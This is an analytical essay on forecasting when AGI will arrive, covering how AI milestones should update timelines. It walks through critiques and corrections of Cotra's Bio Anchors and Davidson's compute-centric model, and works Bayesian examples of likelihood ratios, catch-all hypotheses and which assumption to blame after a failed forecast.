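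We also can't judge how much an AI success means by how hard the task is for humans. It is often easier to make a machine play checkers like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging of domains, but Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, which most people can play and which requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

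Part of Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" has aged badly. It listed "carrying on a conversation" among the things that turn out to be hardest for machines, and ChatGPT came out the following year. One could reply that ChatGPT converses without the understanding a person would bring. If so, conversation, like chess, didn't require general intelligence after all, and it was a mistake to treat its difficulty as a sign of how far away AGI was.

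In a forum thread about the paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021) thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. The LessWrong commenter had said in 2016 that neural networks lacked a similar ability to learn from very little data. Ngo accepted Moravec's paradox but noted that it also supports the opposite argument. If machines can find hard human tasks easy, some of the intellectual work that AGI requires may be easier for them than it looks to us.

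*The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was new, applied the argument to language models. GPT-4 had done well on a college-level biology exam, and the post concluded that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge had been enough, though almost anyone five years earlier would have said the exam required substantial reasoning. The post also argued that the many tests language models were passing amounted to one achievement, because a qualified person could do each of them in a few minutes, without background on a particular job and without going back to revise. Success on these tests therefore gave little reason to expect success on other kinds of tasks.

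The comparison to the tennis player is good as long as the description of the tasks remains accurate. If models begin to succeed at long projects that need revision and background knowledge, the comparison will no longer apply, and someone who relied on this argument should change her mind.

### The charge that nothing could count against it

One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that "that problem was easier than we thought" can explain away *any* achievement. If someone expects AGI to be distant and doesn't change their estimate when machines do impressive things, no result short of AGI could contradict their view. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about Hanson on Sam Harris's podcast, where he summed up his reply as "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending".

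Someone who moves her AGI date later when AI disappoints but leaves it alone when AI succeeds breaks a rule of probability. Her estimate today should be the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a failure would move her estimate later, a success has to move it at least slightly earlier.

The changes to a forecast don't have to be the same size. Someone who was almost sure that AI would beat a benchmark should barely change her AGI date if it does, but should change it a lot if it doesn't. She can't, however, expect every possible result to leave her date the same or later.

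This creates a problem for an argument in *The AI Progress Paradox*, which compares AGI to self-driving cars. Engineers had to put vehicles on real roads to discover problems such as people placing traffic cones on the bonnet. Each success reveals more of the remaining work, so the goal seems to recede almost as fast as we approach it. This may have happened to many forecasters, but anyone who knows about it in advance should add the hidden work to her estimate now. Then an ordinary success that reveals an ordinary number of new problems still leaves less work than before, and her expected date shouldn't keep slipping.

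The reader went too far in wanting people to shorten their AGI timelines in proportion to how impressive an achievement is. Success at chess was very impressive but turned out to be weak evidence about AGI, so our amazement is a poor guide to how much we should revise. The charge also doesn't apply to Mowshowitz, who allowed for a small revision after each surprise, and small revisions add up. "The problem was easy" is a plausible explanation for one early success, but after ten early successes in a row on unrelated problems, it is more natural to conclude that the field is moving faster.

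### Naming the achievements in advance

The best answer to the charge is to say beforehand which achievements would change your mind, as Hanson did. He said that two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one, and he proposed a test using citations. The spread of citations is very similar in most fields, with a few papers getting far more than the rest. If machine learning progressed in unusually large jumps, he would expect its citations to be more concentrated than in other fields.

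Anyone with the data can run the citation test, but it has two limits. Hanson noted that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, every field would show the same pattern, however large its jumps were. The test also addresses his dispute with Yudkowsky over whether progress comes in jumps, not whether his estimate of centuries was wrong. AGI could arrive soon through many small steps.

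"Two big jumps in a row" is vaguer, because Hanson didn't specify how big a jump must be or how soon the second must follow. After GPT-3 appeared, Kokotajlo commented on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post that many of the same things could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple design and a lot of computing power beat more specialized programs. Whether this was the second jump depends on the size and timing required.

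TsviBT (2023) makes a more detailed case in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next ten to fifteen years and a median of about 2075. He defined AGI as a system that could change the world on the scale that humanity has, by working out how to work things out. He complained that people who saw impressive behaviour from language models concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent, when they should also have concluded that the behaviour needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Nick Tarleton replied in a comment that this second conclusion weakens the case for earlier AGI but doesn't cancel it.

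TsviBT later compared language models to search engines. If we ignore where the text comes from, a search engine is a machine that produces first-rate poetry after a few keystrokes. This doesn't amaze us because we know a person wrote the poem. He thinks something similar, though less obvious, is true of language models, whose concepts come mostly from their training data.

Readers pressed TsviBT for something specific that would change his mind. He first answered that a model would have to understand things deeply, for example by finding new analogies and reshaping an idea to fit new facts. He then described an experiment in which developers would remove everything related to angular momentum from a model's training data. He would be impressed if the model could still learn to answer questions about it from a few examples. When Tarleton later returned to this example, TsviBT called it underspecified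 and confused, and said he wouldn't be very surprised if a near-future model passed.

Ben Pace, another commenter, offered a version that outsiders could judge more easily. He suggested that TsviBT's view implied that language models would not produce, within three years, any new and useful concept that a tenth of the people in some industry or research field adopted, or that appeared in a widely cited paper. TsviBT roughly agreed, but said that a model would really change his mind if it produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate. Pace's deadline passed in July 2026. To score the prediction, someone would have to separate the concepts that models came up with from those that people came up with while using models.

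In a later exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked for a bar that a third party could judge. TsviBT named three achievements:

- A system comes up on its own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those that human mathematicians come up with.
- A system does insightful science on its own.
- A system matches the language models of the day with 300 times less training data.

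The data requirement is the easiest to check because it contains a number. TsviBT immediately noticed that someone could get around it by training a small model on the internal workings of a large one and claiming to have used little data. He said he wouldn't count that, which is reasonable, and it was better to say so before anyone tried. But elsewhere in the thread he said that a system with very little human training data and roughly GPT-4's abilities would leave him confused and somewhat more scared, without necessarily meaning that AGI was about to arrive. He didn't say how far his AGI date would move if a system met the requirement.

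The requirement for new mathematical concepts is less precise but closer to what he cares about. A proof of a famous open problem wouldn't meet it, because a system might find the proof by combining existing concepts. "Insightful science" is too vague to use unless people agree on how much human help is allowed.

TsviBT doubts that checkable milestones are the right standard. Developers train AI systems on short tasks with clear scores, and those tasks are also the easiest to write into a bet. If we insist on achievements that are easy to check, we may therefore select the very ones that give the least evidence about general intelligence. He points out that we routinely rely on judgements we can't spell out, as when a court decides what a defendant intended.

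But courts also choose who will decide a case before they hear the evidence. Someone who expects AGI to be distant could do the same by naming a few mathematicians, asking them each year whether a machine has produced concepts as good as their colleagues', and saying in advance how many years she would take off her median forecast if they said yes.

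## The case for correcting the assumption that failed

A forecaster who has named in advance the results that would change her mind still has to decide what to change. If she calculated her AGI date from stated assumptions, she can correct the one that failed and keep the rest, whereas if the date came from an overall judgement, she can only move it by an amount that feels right.

The best-documented attempt to correct a failed assumption concerns Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. AI improved much faster overall in the early 2020s than the report's inputs allowed. Because Cotra had written those inputs down, other people could compare each one with what happened.

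### From a brain to a date

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors*, his earlier summary of her report, that such AI would probably need to be about as smart as people.

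The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a neural network that performs the same amount when it runs.
3. Lower that requirement year by year as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford for a single training run, and find the year in which it meets the requirement.

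Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them. Most of the guesswork is in step 2. A network that gets feedback within a second can get far more practice from the same computation than one that has to wait a year, so Cotra made separate estimates for planning horizons from seconds to years. She also included comparisons that didn't start from one person's brain, such as the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, since evolution eventually produced human intelligence. She weighted these "anchors" by how plausible she found them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

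Steps 3 and 4 are easier to follow as one quantity, effective compute. Open Philanthropy gives the formula in its report on a later model:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

If a developer can buy twice as much computation and better algorithms make each FLOP twice as useful, effective compute has risen fourfold.

Tom Davidson set out that later model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* in 2023. He forecast when AI would readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and he allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research before they reached that level. Alexander gives the model's median as 2043, ten years before Cotra's. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that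 could do them all.

### The growth estimate that failed

In February 2026, Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had estimated that algorithmic progress would reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The measured factor was 3.0. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they had left out the length of training runs, which had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

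Alexander wrote that the two had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. He also gave 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation, before counting better algorithms. Both figures can be right. Multiplying the measured physical growth of 3.6 by algorithmic progress of 3.0 gives roughly 10.7. Dividing the expected total of 3.6 by the expected algorithmic progress of 1.3 gives an expected physical growth of about 2.8 times a year.

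Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be that report card, shows a wider gap than Alexander does. It gives growth in effective compute as about 2.5 times a year under Davidson's original settings and about 12 times a year in Epoch AI's data. The settings it lists together imply that physical computation grows about 1.9 times a year, whereas Epoch AI measured four to five. On those figures, physical computation accounts for about half of the shortfall, so Davidson's model had two bad inputs rather than the one bad input and few small errors that Alexander's account suggests.

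Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 each year.

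Cotra then slowed the rate further, to roughly a halving every two and a half years. She reasoned that many researchers had worked directly on narrow tests like image recognition, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three, and that some readers would reasonably adjust it the other way.

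Alexander says the error arose because algorithmic progress looks up to ten times faster or slower depending on the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the improvements for that task, but they still had plenty to find at the frontier.

The corrected figure is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of between three and four times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gets 16 to 60 times by tracking the least training computation any model had used to reach a given score. That figure includes improvements made after the main training run, so it should not simply replace the 3.0. *Takeoff speeds update* uses a lower figure, 1.5, in its pessimistic scenario, because some critics think Epoch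 AI's method mixes up running existing models more cheaply with making new ones better. Even 1.5 is higher than what Cotra assumed, so there is little dispute that her assumption should be corrected upward, though the size of the correction is disputed.

### What the corrected numbers give

Alexander describes the distance to be covered in Bio Anchors as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

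| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Davidson's settings in *Takeoff speeds update*) | 30.2 | about 2050 |
| 3.6 times (what Alexander says both expected) | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| 8.3 times (the same, with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 | about 2033 |
| 10.7 times (measured, according to Alexander) | 11.7 | about 2032 |

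On Alexander's figures, correcting one input moves the date by eight and a half years, and correcting the rest adds little more than one.

The calculation treats the distance as one number, though Cotra spread her estimates over many orders of magnitude. It leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research, which would bring the date forward. It also assumes constant growth, which probably makes the dates in the later rows too early. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that physical computation can keep growing at its present pace only until around 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on datacentres for the next generation of models. Epoch AI also calculates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training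 computation since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep the trend going.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In *Takeoff speeds update*, those numbers alone move the full automation of the economy from 2040 only to late 2034. "Full automation" here means that AI could do any task people did in 2020 at a competitive price, after at most a year of adapting it to the work.

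The rest of the shift comes from a second change, which lowers the training computation that AGI requires from 10³⁶ FLOP (with 2022 algorithms) to about 2 × 10³². The lower figure starts from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If AI had already passed 2.5%, a little over five remained. This change alone gives an AGI date of 2032, and the two together give late 2028. The mean over a range of scenarios, including some with slower growth, is 2030.

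The author calls the new growth rates uncontroversial but concedes that the automation figure is more debatable and hard to ground in data. The supporting evidence includes a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the best models of late 2024 scored as well on research engineering problems as human experts did in about four hours. Estimating a percentage of all AI research from that result requires a large extrapolation. The measured part of the correction therefore gives a date in the mid-2030s, and reaching 2030 requires an additional judgement about how close AI already is.

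Alexander notes that 2030 fits what people in the field now expect. This is mild reassurance at best, since they could be wrong. AGI hasn't arrived, so we don't yet know whether the 2052 forecast was too late, but Epoch AI's data are evidence against the growth rate it assumed.

### Cotra's revision, and what single values hide

Cotra had changed her mind well before the report card. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was 2040, twelve years earlier than in the report.

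She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered her bar for what AI would need to do. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they first get AI developers that make the field ten times faster, they would need only one year.

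Second, she had assumed that transformative AI must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Training a model to do that might require having it master many complex skills from scratch, and each attempt would take a lot of computation but count as only one example. She now thought that AI could speed up AI research without this ability at first, because it would mostly be writing code similar to the code it had trained on. That made the short planning horizons in Bio Anchors, which require the least computation, more plausible.

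These reasons shorten the distance to AGI, while the report card's first correction increases the assumed speed of progress. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* did ask about speed, pointing out that newer data suggested algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year rather than every two and a half years. So Cotra's date moved by about a decade for reasons largely separate from the error that Alexander later emphasised. This makes it harder to treat the model as sound except for one faulty part. If changing any of several inputs can shift the result by ten years, a more believable date doesn't show that the right input was corrected.

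The same post led to a dispute about an update that seemed to go the wrong way. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data, and that they could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Applying this finding to Bio Anchors makes its AGI forecast later, because Cotra had set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of that size should be trained on more data than she had allowed for. A commenter objected that developers could still train in the old way, so finding a more efficient method could hardly make AGI harder to reach. Another replied that the later date does follow if evolution trained the brain roughly optimally. If the first commenter was right, using a more accurate number makes the forecast worse, and the model needs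 a change in how its parts connect.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised Cotra's model for a different reason. It used single values for core inputs such as algorithmic progress and how long the price of computation takes to halve. He thought the model was overconfident because it didn't use distributions that could change over time. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data.

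A hypothetical example illustrates his point. Growth in physical computation stays at 2.8 times a year and the distance to AGI at twelve orders of magnitude. If Cotra had given a 60% chance to algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year, 20% to the 1.7 in Hernandez and Brown's data and 20% to 3.0, those rates would have led to AGI in 2042, 2038 and 2033. Her median would still have been 2042, but she would have given a one-in-five chance to AGI by 2033. Learning that 3.0 was right would then have confirmed a possibility she had already allowed for. With 1.3 as the only value, AGI by 2033 would require a distance much shorter than twelve orders of magnitude.

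### The objection that the anchors have no link to AGI

Yudkowsky rejected Bio Anchors altogether in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that because nobody knew how to build AGI, nobody could say how much computation it would need compared with the brain. A machine that works differently might need far more or far less. He also expected new ideas to change the requirement in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not capture. Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but which was ordinary technology by 1920.

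On this view, better growth rates don't help, because they only show more exactly how fast AI is approaching an arbitrarily chosen point. People who think the method failed also argue that multiplying several rough guesses often works surprisingly well, but only if every guess is roughly right. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be off by a factor of four or five. If one guess has no connection to the true value, the product is unreliable however careful the other four are.

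Averaging the anchors doesn't solve this problem. An average improves on its components when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, such as several surveys of one population. Most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematode worms, and it isn't clear how their nervous systems relate to the amount of training an AI needs. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes if you keep only the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days. That is a fair answer to the worry that the worms distorted the result, but the whole forecast then depends on the brain comparison, and the fact that two doubtful anchors cancel out doesn't support that comparison.

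The brain comparison also has a weakness, which David Schneider-Joseph raised in response to Alexander's review and Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much worse the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain, and she settled on about two and a half orders of magnitude, give or take one. Her reference points included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys, how solar panels compare with leaves, and how much computation a modern chip gets from each watt. Most of these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached almost the same answer.

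Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress makes this problem bigger. Suppose a forecaster had made the same comparison in 2000 and allowed for twenty years of better algorithms. At 1.3 times a year, her requirement would have fallen by about 2.3 orders of magnitude by 2020, and at 3.0 times a year, by 9.5. Because nothing ties the comparison to 2020, the choice of starting year matters much more at the faster rate. The 9.5 figure is probably too high, since rates from the 2020s may not apply to the years before deep learning, but the point doesn't depend on the exact number.

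Alexander answers Yudkowsky mostly on empirical grounds. He argues that computation did drive progress after 2020, that measured performance mostly followed the expected curves, and that no new paradigm replaced deep learning. Critics of his review reply that test-time computation is a new paradigm, in which a model spends extra computation while it answers, for example by reasoning at length first. GPT-5 used perhaps ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, or less, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If progress continued anyway, some of it came from a source that Bio Anchors didn't measure.

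Alexander accepts that progress sped up around 2024, as shown by the length of task that AI systems can complete, but he considers the change too small to register over twelve orders of magnitude. Others think the change is important but doubt that it can last, because very long answers soon cost more than paying a person to do the work. Test-time computation does show that something outside Cotra's inputs can matter within five years. But developers added it to models they still trained in much the same way, and it did not make the old approach obsolete. Anyone who counts it as the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted is reading his forecast generously in hindsight, which is what the critics accuse Alexander of doing with Cotra's.

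Yudkowsky's second argument doesn't need a new paradigm. If deep learning weren't going to produce AGI until the 2050s, people would have decades to find something better, so AGI should come sooner either way. Alexander thinks this was basically right, and it applies to any forecast that rules out new methods for thirty years. But it gives no estimate of how much sooner. People know what to dispute in Cotra's forecast because each of its inputs could turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030, so there was little in his forecast to test.

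### Repairing a model and rescuing it

A model with many inputs can produce many dates. Bio Anchors gives about 2090 with the XPT superforecasters' inputs, and the calculation above gives about 2032 with Epoch AI's growth rates. Someone who already believes in a date can search for the input that produces it and call the change a correction, and if that is always allowed, no result will count against the model.

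Correcting the failed assumption should start with evidence that doesn't depend on when people expect AGI. Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation models needed to reach a given performance, and its estimate would have been the same if everyone had expected AGI in 2100. The XPT figures, by contrast, were forecasts, and some had failed by 2024. The 2.5% estimate of how much AI research AI could automate has some evidence behind it, but someone who already thought AGI was close would find it easier to accept.

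The case for correcting a faulty input is also stronger if someone suspected it beforehand. Cotra called algorithmic progress the part she had researched least. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the model depended on computation continuing to get cheaper, but also mentioned that its forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image recognition. Hobbhahn objected to the algorithm forecast in 2022. So Alexander was not searching the model after the fact for something to blame. But most readers seem to have missed for nearly six years that the brain comparison had no link to 2020.

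A fair correction must also include the factors that slow growth. If measured growth replaces expected growth, the calculation should include the limits on spending and on the length of training runs. *Takeoff speeds update* slows the growth of physical computation for this reason, from about four times a year to two and a half times by the early 2030s. Its author also admits that the model assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it, which probably makes the final stage too fast.

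By these standards, the correction to the growth rate is a repair. The estimate of the distance to AGI is much weaker, because nobody has measured that distance and both attempts to shorten it, Cotra's lower bar and the 2.5% estimate, are judgements. Faster growth makes errors in the distance matter less. Each order of magnitude of error moves the date by 1.8 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but by only about one year at 10.7 times. Someone who trusted the faster rate but thought the distance could be wrong by four orders of magnitude either way would have a range of about eight years, or more if growth slows after 2030. That range assumes that enough effective compute would produce AGI, which is in question if Yudkowsky was right about the anchors. A forecast therefore also needs a separate probability that the whole model is wrong.

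A repaired model should also make new predictions that can fail. In the central scenario of *Takeoff speeds update*, AI can automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Its pessimistic scenario doesn't reach full automation until about 2036. Suppose AI can do only a tenth of the work at the end of 2027. The author could reasonably conclude that AI had further to go than he thought and move the date back. If he instead decided that AI had been able to do less in 2024 than he had estimated, and must therefore be improving fast enough to keep 2030 in reach, he would be protecting the model from a failed prediction.

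## How far a single surprise should move a probability

A forecaster can correct a failed assumption only if she knows which one failed. Often she has only a probability of AGI and an event she didn't expect. She can still work out how far to move the probability if she can estimate how likely the event was under each possibility she is considering.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, and the rule is:

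odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving "early", meaning within 15 years. She also gives AI a 10% chance of reaching a certain milestone this year, and it does. The table shows two ways she could have arrived at the 10%.

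| | Milestone closely tied to AGI | Milestone barely tied to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone if AGI is early | 20% | 11% |
| Chance of the milestone if AGI is late | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Overall chance of the milestone | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 1.15 |
| Early AGI, if the milestone happens | 60% | 33% |
| Early AGI, if it doesn't | 26.7% | 29.7% |

In the first case, odds of 3 to 7, or 30%, become 10.5 to 7, or 60%. In the second, they become about 3.4 to 7, or 33%. The milestone was equally improbable in both cases, but the probability rises by 30 percentage points in the first and only about 3 in the second.

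An event's improbability limits how far it can move a forecaster's probability, but doesn't determine how far it should. If a forecaster gives early AGI a 30% chance, a milestone she thought 10% likely could raise that to 100%, provided the milestone could never happen without early AGI. A milestone she thought 90% likely could raise it to 33.3% at most, even if early AGI guaranteed the milestone.

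Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise* makes the same point by measuring surprise in bits, where each halving of an event's probability adds one bit. In the first column, the milestone carries 2.3 bits of surprise if AGI is early and 4.1 if it is late. In the second column, the figures are 3.2 and 3.4. Only the difference in surprise between the two hypotheses counts as evidence, and in the second column it is just about 0.2 bits.

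Much of the dispute about Go is over how much more likely an early win was if AGI was near than if it was far away. Mowshowitz and Hanson thought the two probabilities were almost equal, while Yudkowsky thought the win was considerably more likely if AGI was near. Pointing out how few people had expected AlphaGo to win could not settle this disagreement.

People also seem to revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to frequent, minor benchmark results and underreact to the rare results that strongly indicate whether AGI will come early or late.

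### What happens if the milestone doesn't come

The last row of the table follows from the rule that forbids updating only when AI disappoints: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky derives it in two lines. The probability of early AGI is the probability of early AGI with the milestone plus the probability of early AGI without it. Rewriting each part gives:

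P(early) = P(early | milestone) × P(milestone) + P(early | no milestone) × P(no milestone)

The first column gives 60% × 0.1 + 26.7% × 0.9 and the second gives 33% × 0.1 + 29.7% × 0.9, both of which come to 30%. In each case the rise is larger than the fall but less likely, so the two balance. The fall is easy to forget because nobody announces that a milestone hasn't been reached.

The rule allows her to be confident about which way her probability will move. In this example she is 90% sure that it will fall slightly. But the rule limits how likely she can think a large rise is. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If you did, the average of your later probabilities would be higher than your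 present one.

Carlsmith was writing about the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the limit also applies to timelines. Someone who gives AGI before 2035 a 2% chance must think there is at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 20%. If she can easily imagine seeing next year's systems and concluding that AGI is near, her 2% is already too low.

Large falls have no such limit. You could start at 10% and have a 60% chance of dropping to 5%, as long as you also had a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%.

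Carlsmith also describes a mistake he noticed in himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried one of the newest. If you expected something but weren't certain of it, you can reasonably update when it happens, but only a little. If a milestone you thought 90% likely doubles your probability of early AGI, your earlier probability didn't reflect what you already knew.

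### Doubting the model itself

So far the forecaster has trusted her own estimates of how likely the milestone was. But a missed forecast may also suggest that the model behind those estimates is wrong. She can allow for this by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the models under consideration is right.

In another invented example, a forecaster gives 90% weight to a model she trusts and 10% to the catch-all. An event then happens that had a 2% chance under the model and a 20% chance under the catch-all. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the model and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020 for the catch-all. The model's weight therefore falls from 90% to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.020), or about 47%.

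Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 and the catch-all gives 50%. Her combined probability was 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23% before the event and is about 36% after it. This simplified calculation assumes that the event changes only how much she trusts each one, not the 20% or the 50%.

The result depends heavily on numbers she has little basis for choosing. Throughout the table below, the model assigns a probability of 2% to the event and 20% to AGI by 2040.

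| Starting weight of the catch-all | Its chance for the event | Its chance of AGI by 2040 | Model's weight afterwards | AGI by 2040, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 47% | 23% → 36% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 78% | 23% → 27% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 26% | 23% → 42% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 47% | 20% → 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 47% | 19% → 15% |
| 1% | 20% | 50% | 91% | 20% → 23% |

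In the fourth and fifth rows, she loses as much trust in her model as she does in the first row, but her probability of AGI by 2040 stays the same or falls. Losing trust in a model shortens a timeline only if whatever replaces the model predicts earlier AGI.

A track record can help with some of these numbers. Before the event, her overall probability for it was 3.8%, the sum of the two shares. That is reasonable if events that similar models put at 2% have happened about 4% of the time. If she holds the overall figure at 3.8% and starts by giving her model at least 90%, its weight after the miss is always between 47% and 52%. So she could use a decent record of past forecasts to estimate roughly how much trust to lose in her model. She couldn't use it to work out what the catch-all implies about AGI, because "none of my models is right" doesn't specify a date.

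In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write that adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", would generally change the answer substantially, even if someone could calculate how probable the data are under it. The table supports this, since a hypothesis that starts with a tenth of the probability can hold most of it after one event.

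### Several misses with one cause

Suppose a second event happens that also had a 2% chance under the model and a 20% chance under the catch-all. If the two events are independent under each hypothesis, the model's weight falls again, from 47% to about 8%, and her probability of AGI by 2040 rises to about 47%.

But suppose the events are high scores on two similar benchmarks, both achieved by one new AI system. After the first high score, the second was likely whether or not her model was right. If its probability was then 60% under the model and 80% under the catch-all, the second score lowers the model's weight only from 47% to 40% and raises the probability of AGI by 2040 only from 36% to 38%. If the first score had guaranteed the second, neither number would have changed after the second.

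The relevant probability for each new miss is the one the forecaster would have given it *after* learning of the earlier misses. Misses can share a cause, as Lifland's two did on MATH and MMLU, so ten benchmarks that were beaten earlier than expected may provide ten separate pieces of evidence or little more than one.

Ten missed forecasts that share a cause should count as one piece of evidence. That evidence may still be strong if the cause also drives progress towards AGI, as much faster growth in computation would.

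### Which assumption to blame

The catch-all calculation treats the model as a single thing that is right or wrong, but a forecast normally needs several assumptions. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory makes predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions about measurements and particular circumstances. When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone can't determine which. This is known as the Duhem-Quine thesis, after Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. As Gelman and Shalizi describe it, someone can always blame an auxiliary assumption and keep the core of the theory.

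Probabilities help here because people rarely trust all their assumptions equally. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone to come late because she believes two things:

- AI research as a whole is moving slowly (she is 90% sure).
- This particular task is hard for machines (she is 60% sure).

Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that reaching an AI milestone is hard and 90% confident that research is moving slowly, and she treats these assumptions as independent. She gives the milestone a 2% chance of being reached this year if both are true, and a 20% chance if either is false. If it is reached this year, her confidence falls more in the assumption she trusted less. Her confidence that the task was hard drops from 60% to 22%, while her confidence that research is moving slowly drops only from 90% to 81%.

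Someone else might have been 60% sure that research was slow and 90% sure that the task was hard. After the same milestone, his figures would fall to 22% and 81%. If AGI dates depend mainly on the speed of research, he should revise his date a good deal and she should revise hers slightly. Neither has made an error of reasoning. They disagree because they started with different beliefs, even though both gave the milestone a similarly low probability.

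This gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that a surprise is mostly evidence about the difficulty of the task, but that explanation becomes weaker if the surprises continue. If milestones keep coming early on unrelated tasks, each of which she was 60% sure was hard, her confidence that research is slow falls from 90% to 81% after the first surprise, 66% after the second and 47% after the third. At that point she should think it slightly more likely than not that research is moving faster than she believed.

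Forecasters should write down their confidence in each assumption beforehand, because after a forecast fails, anyone can claim to have doubted whichever assumption is easiest to give up.

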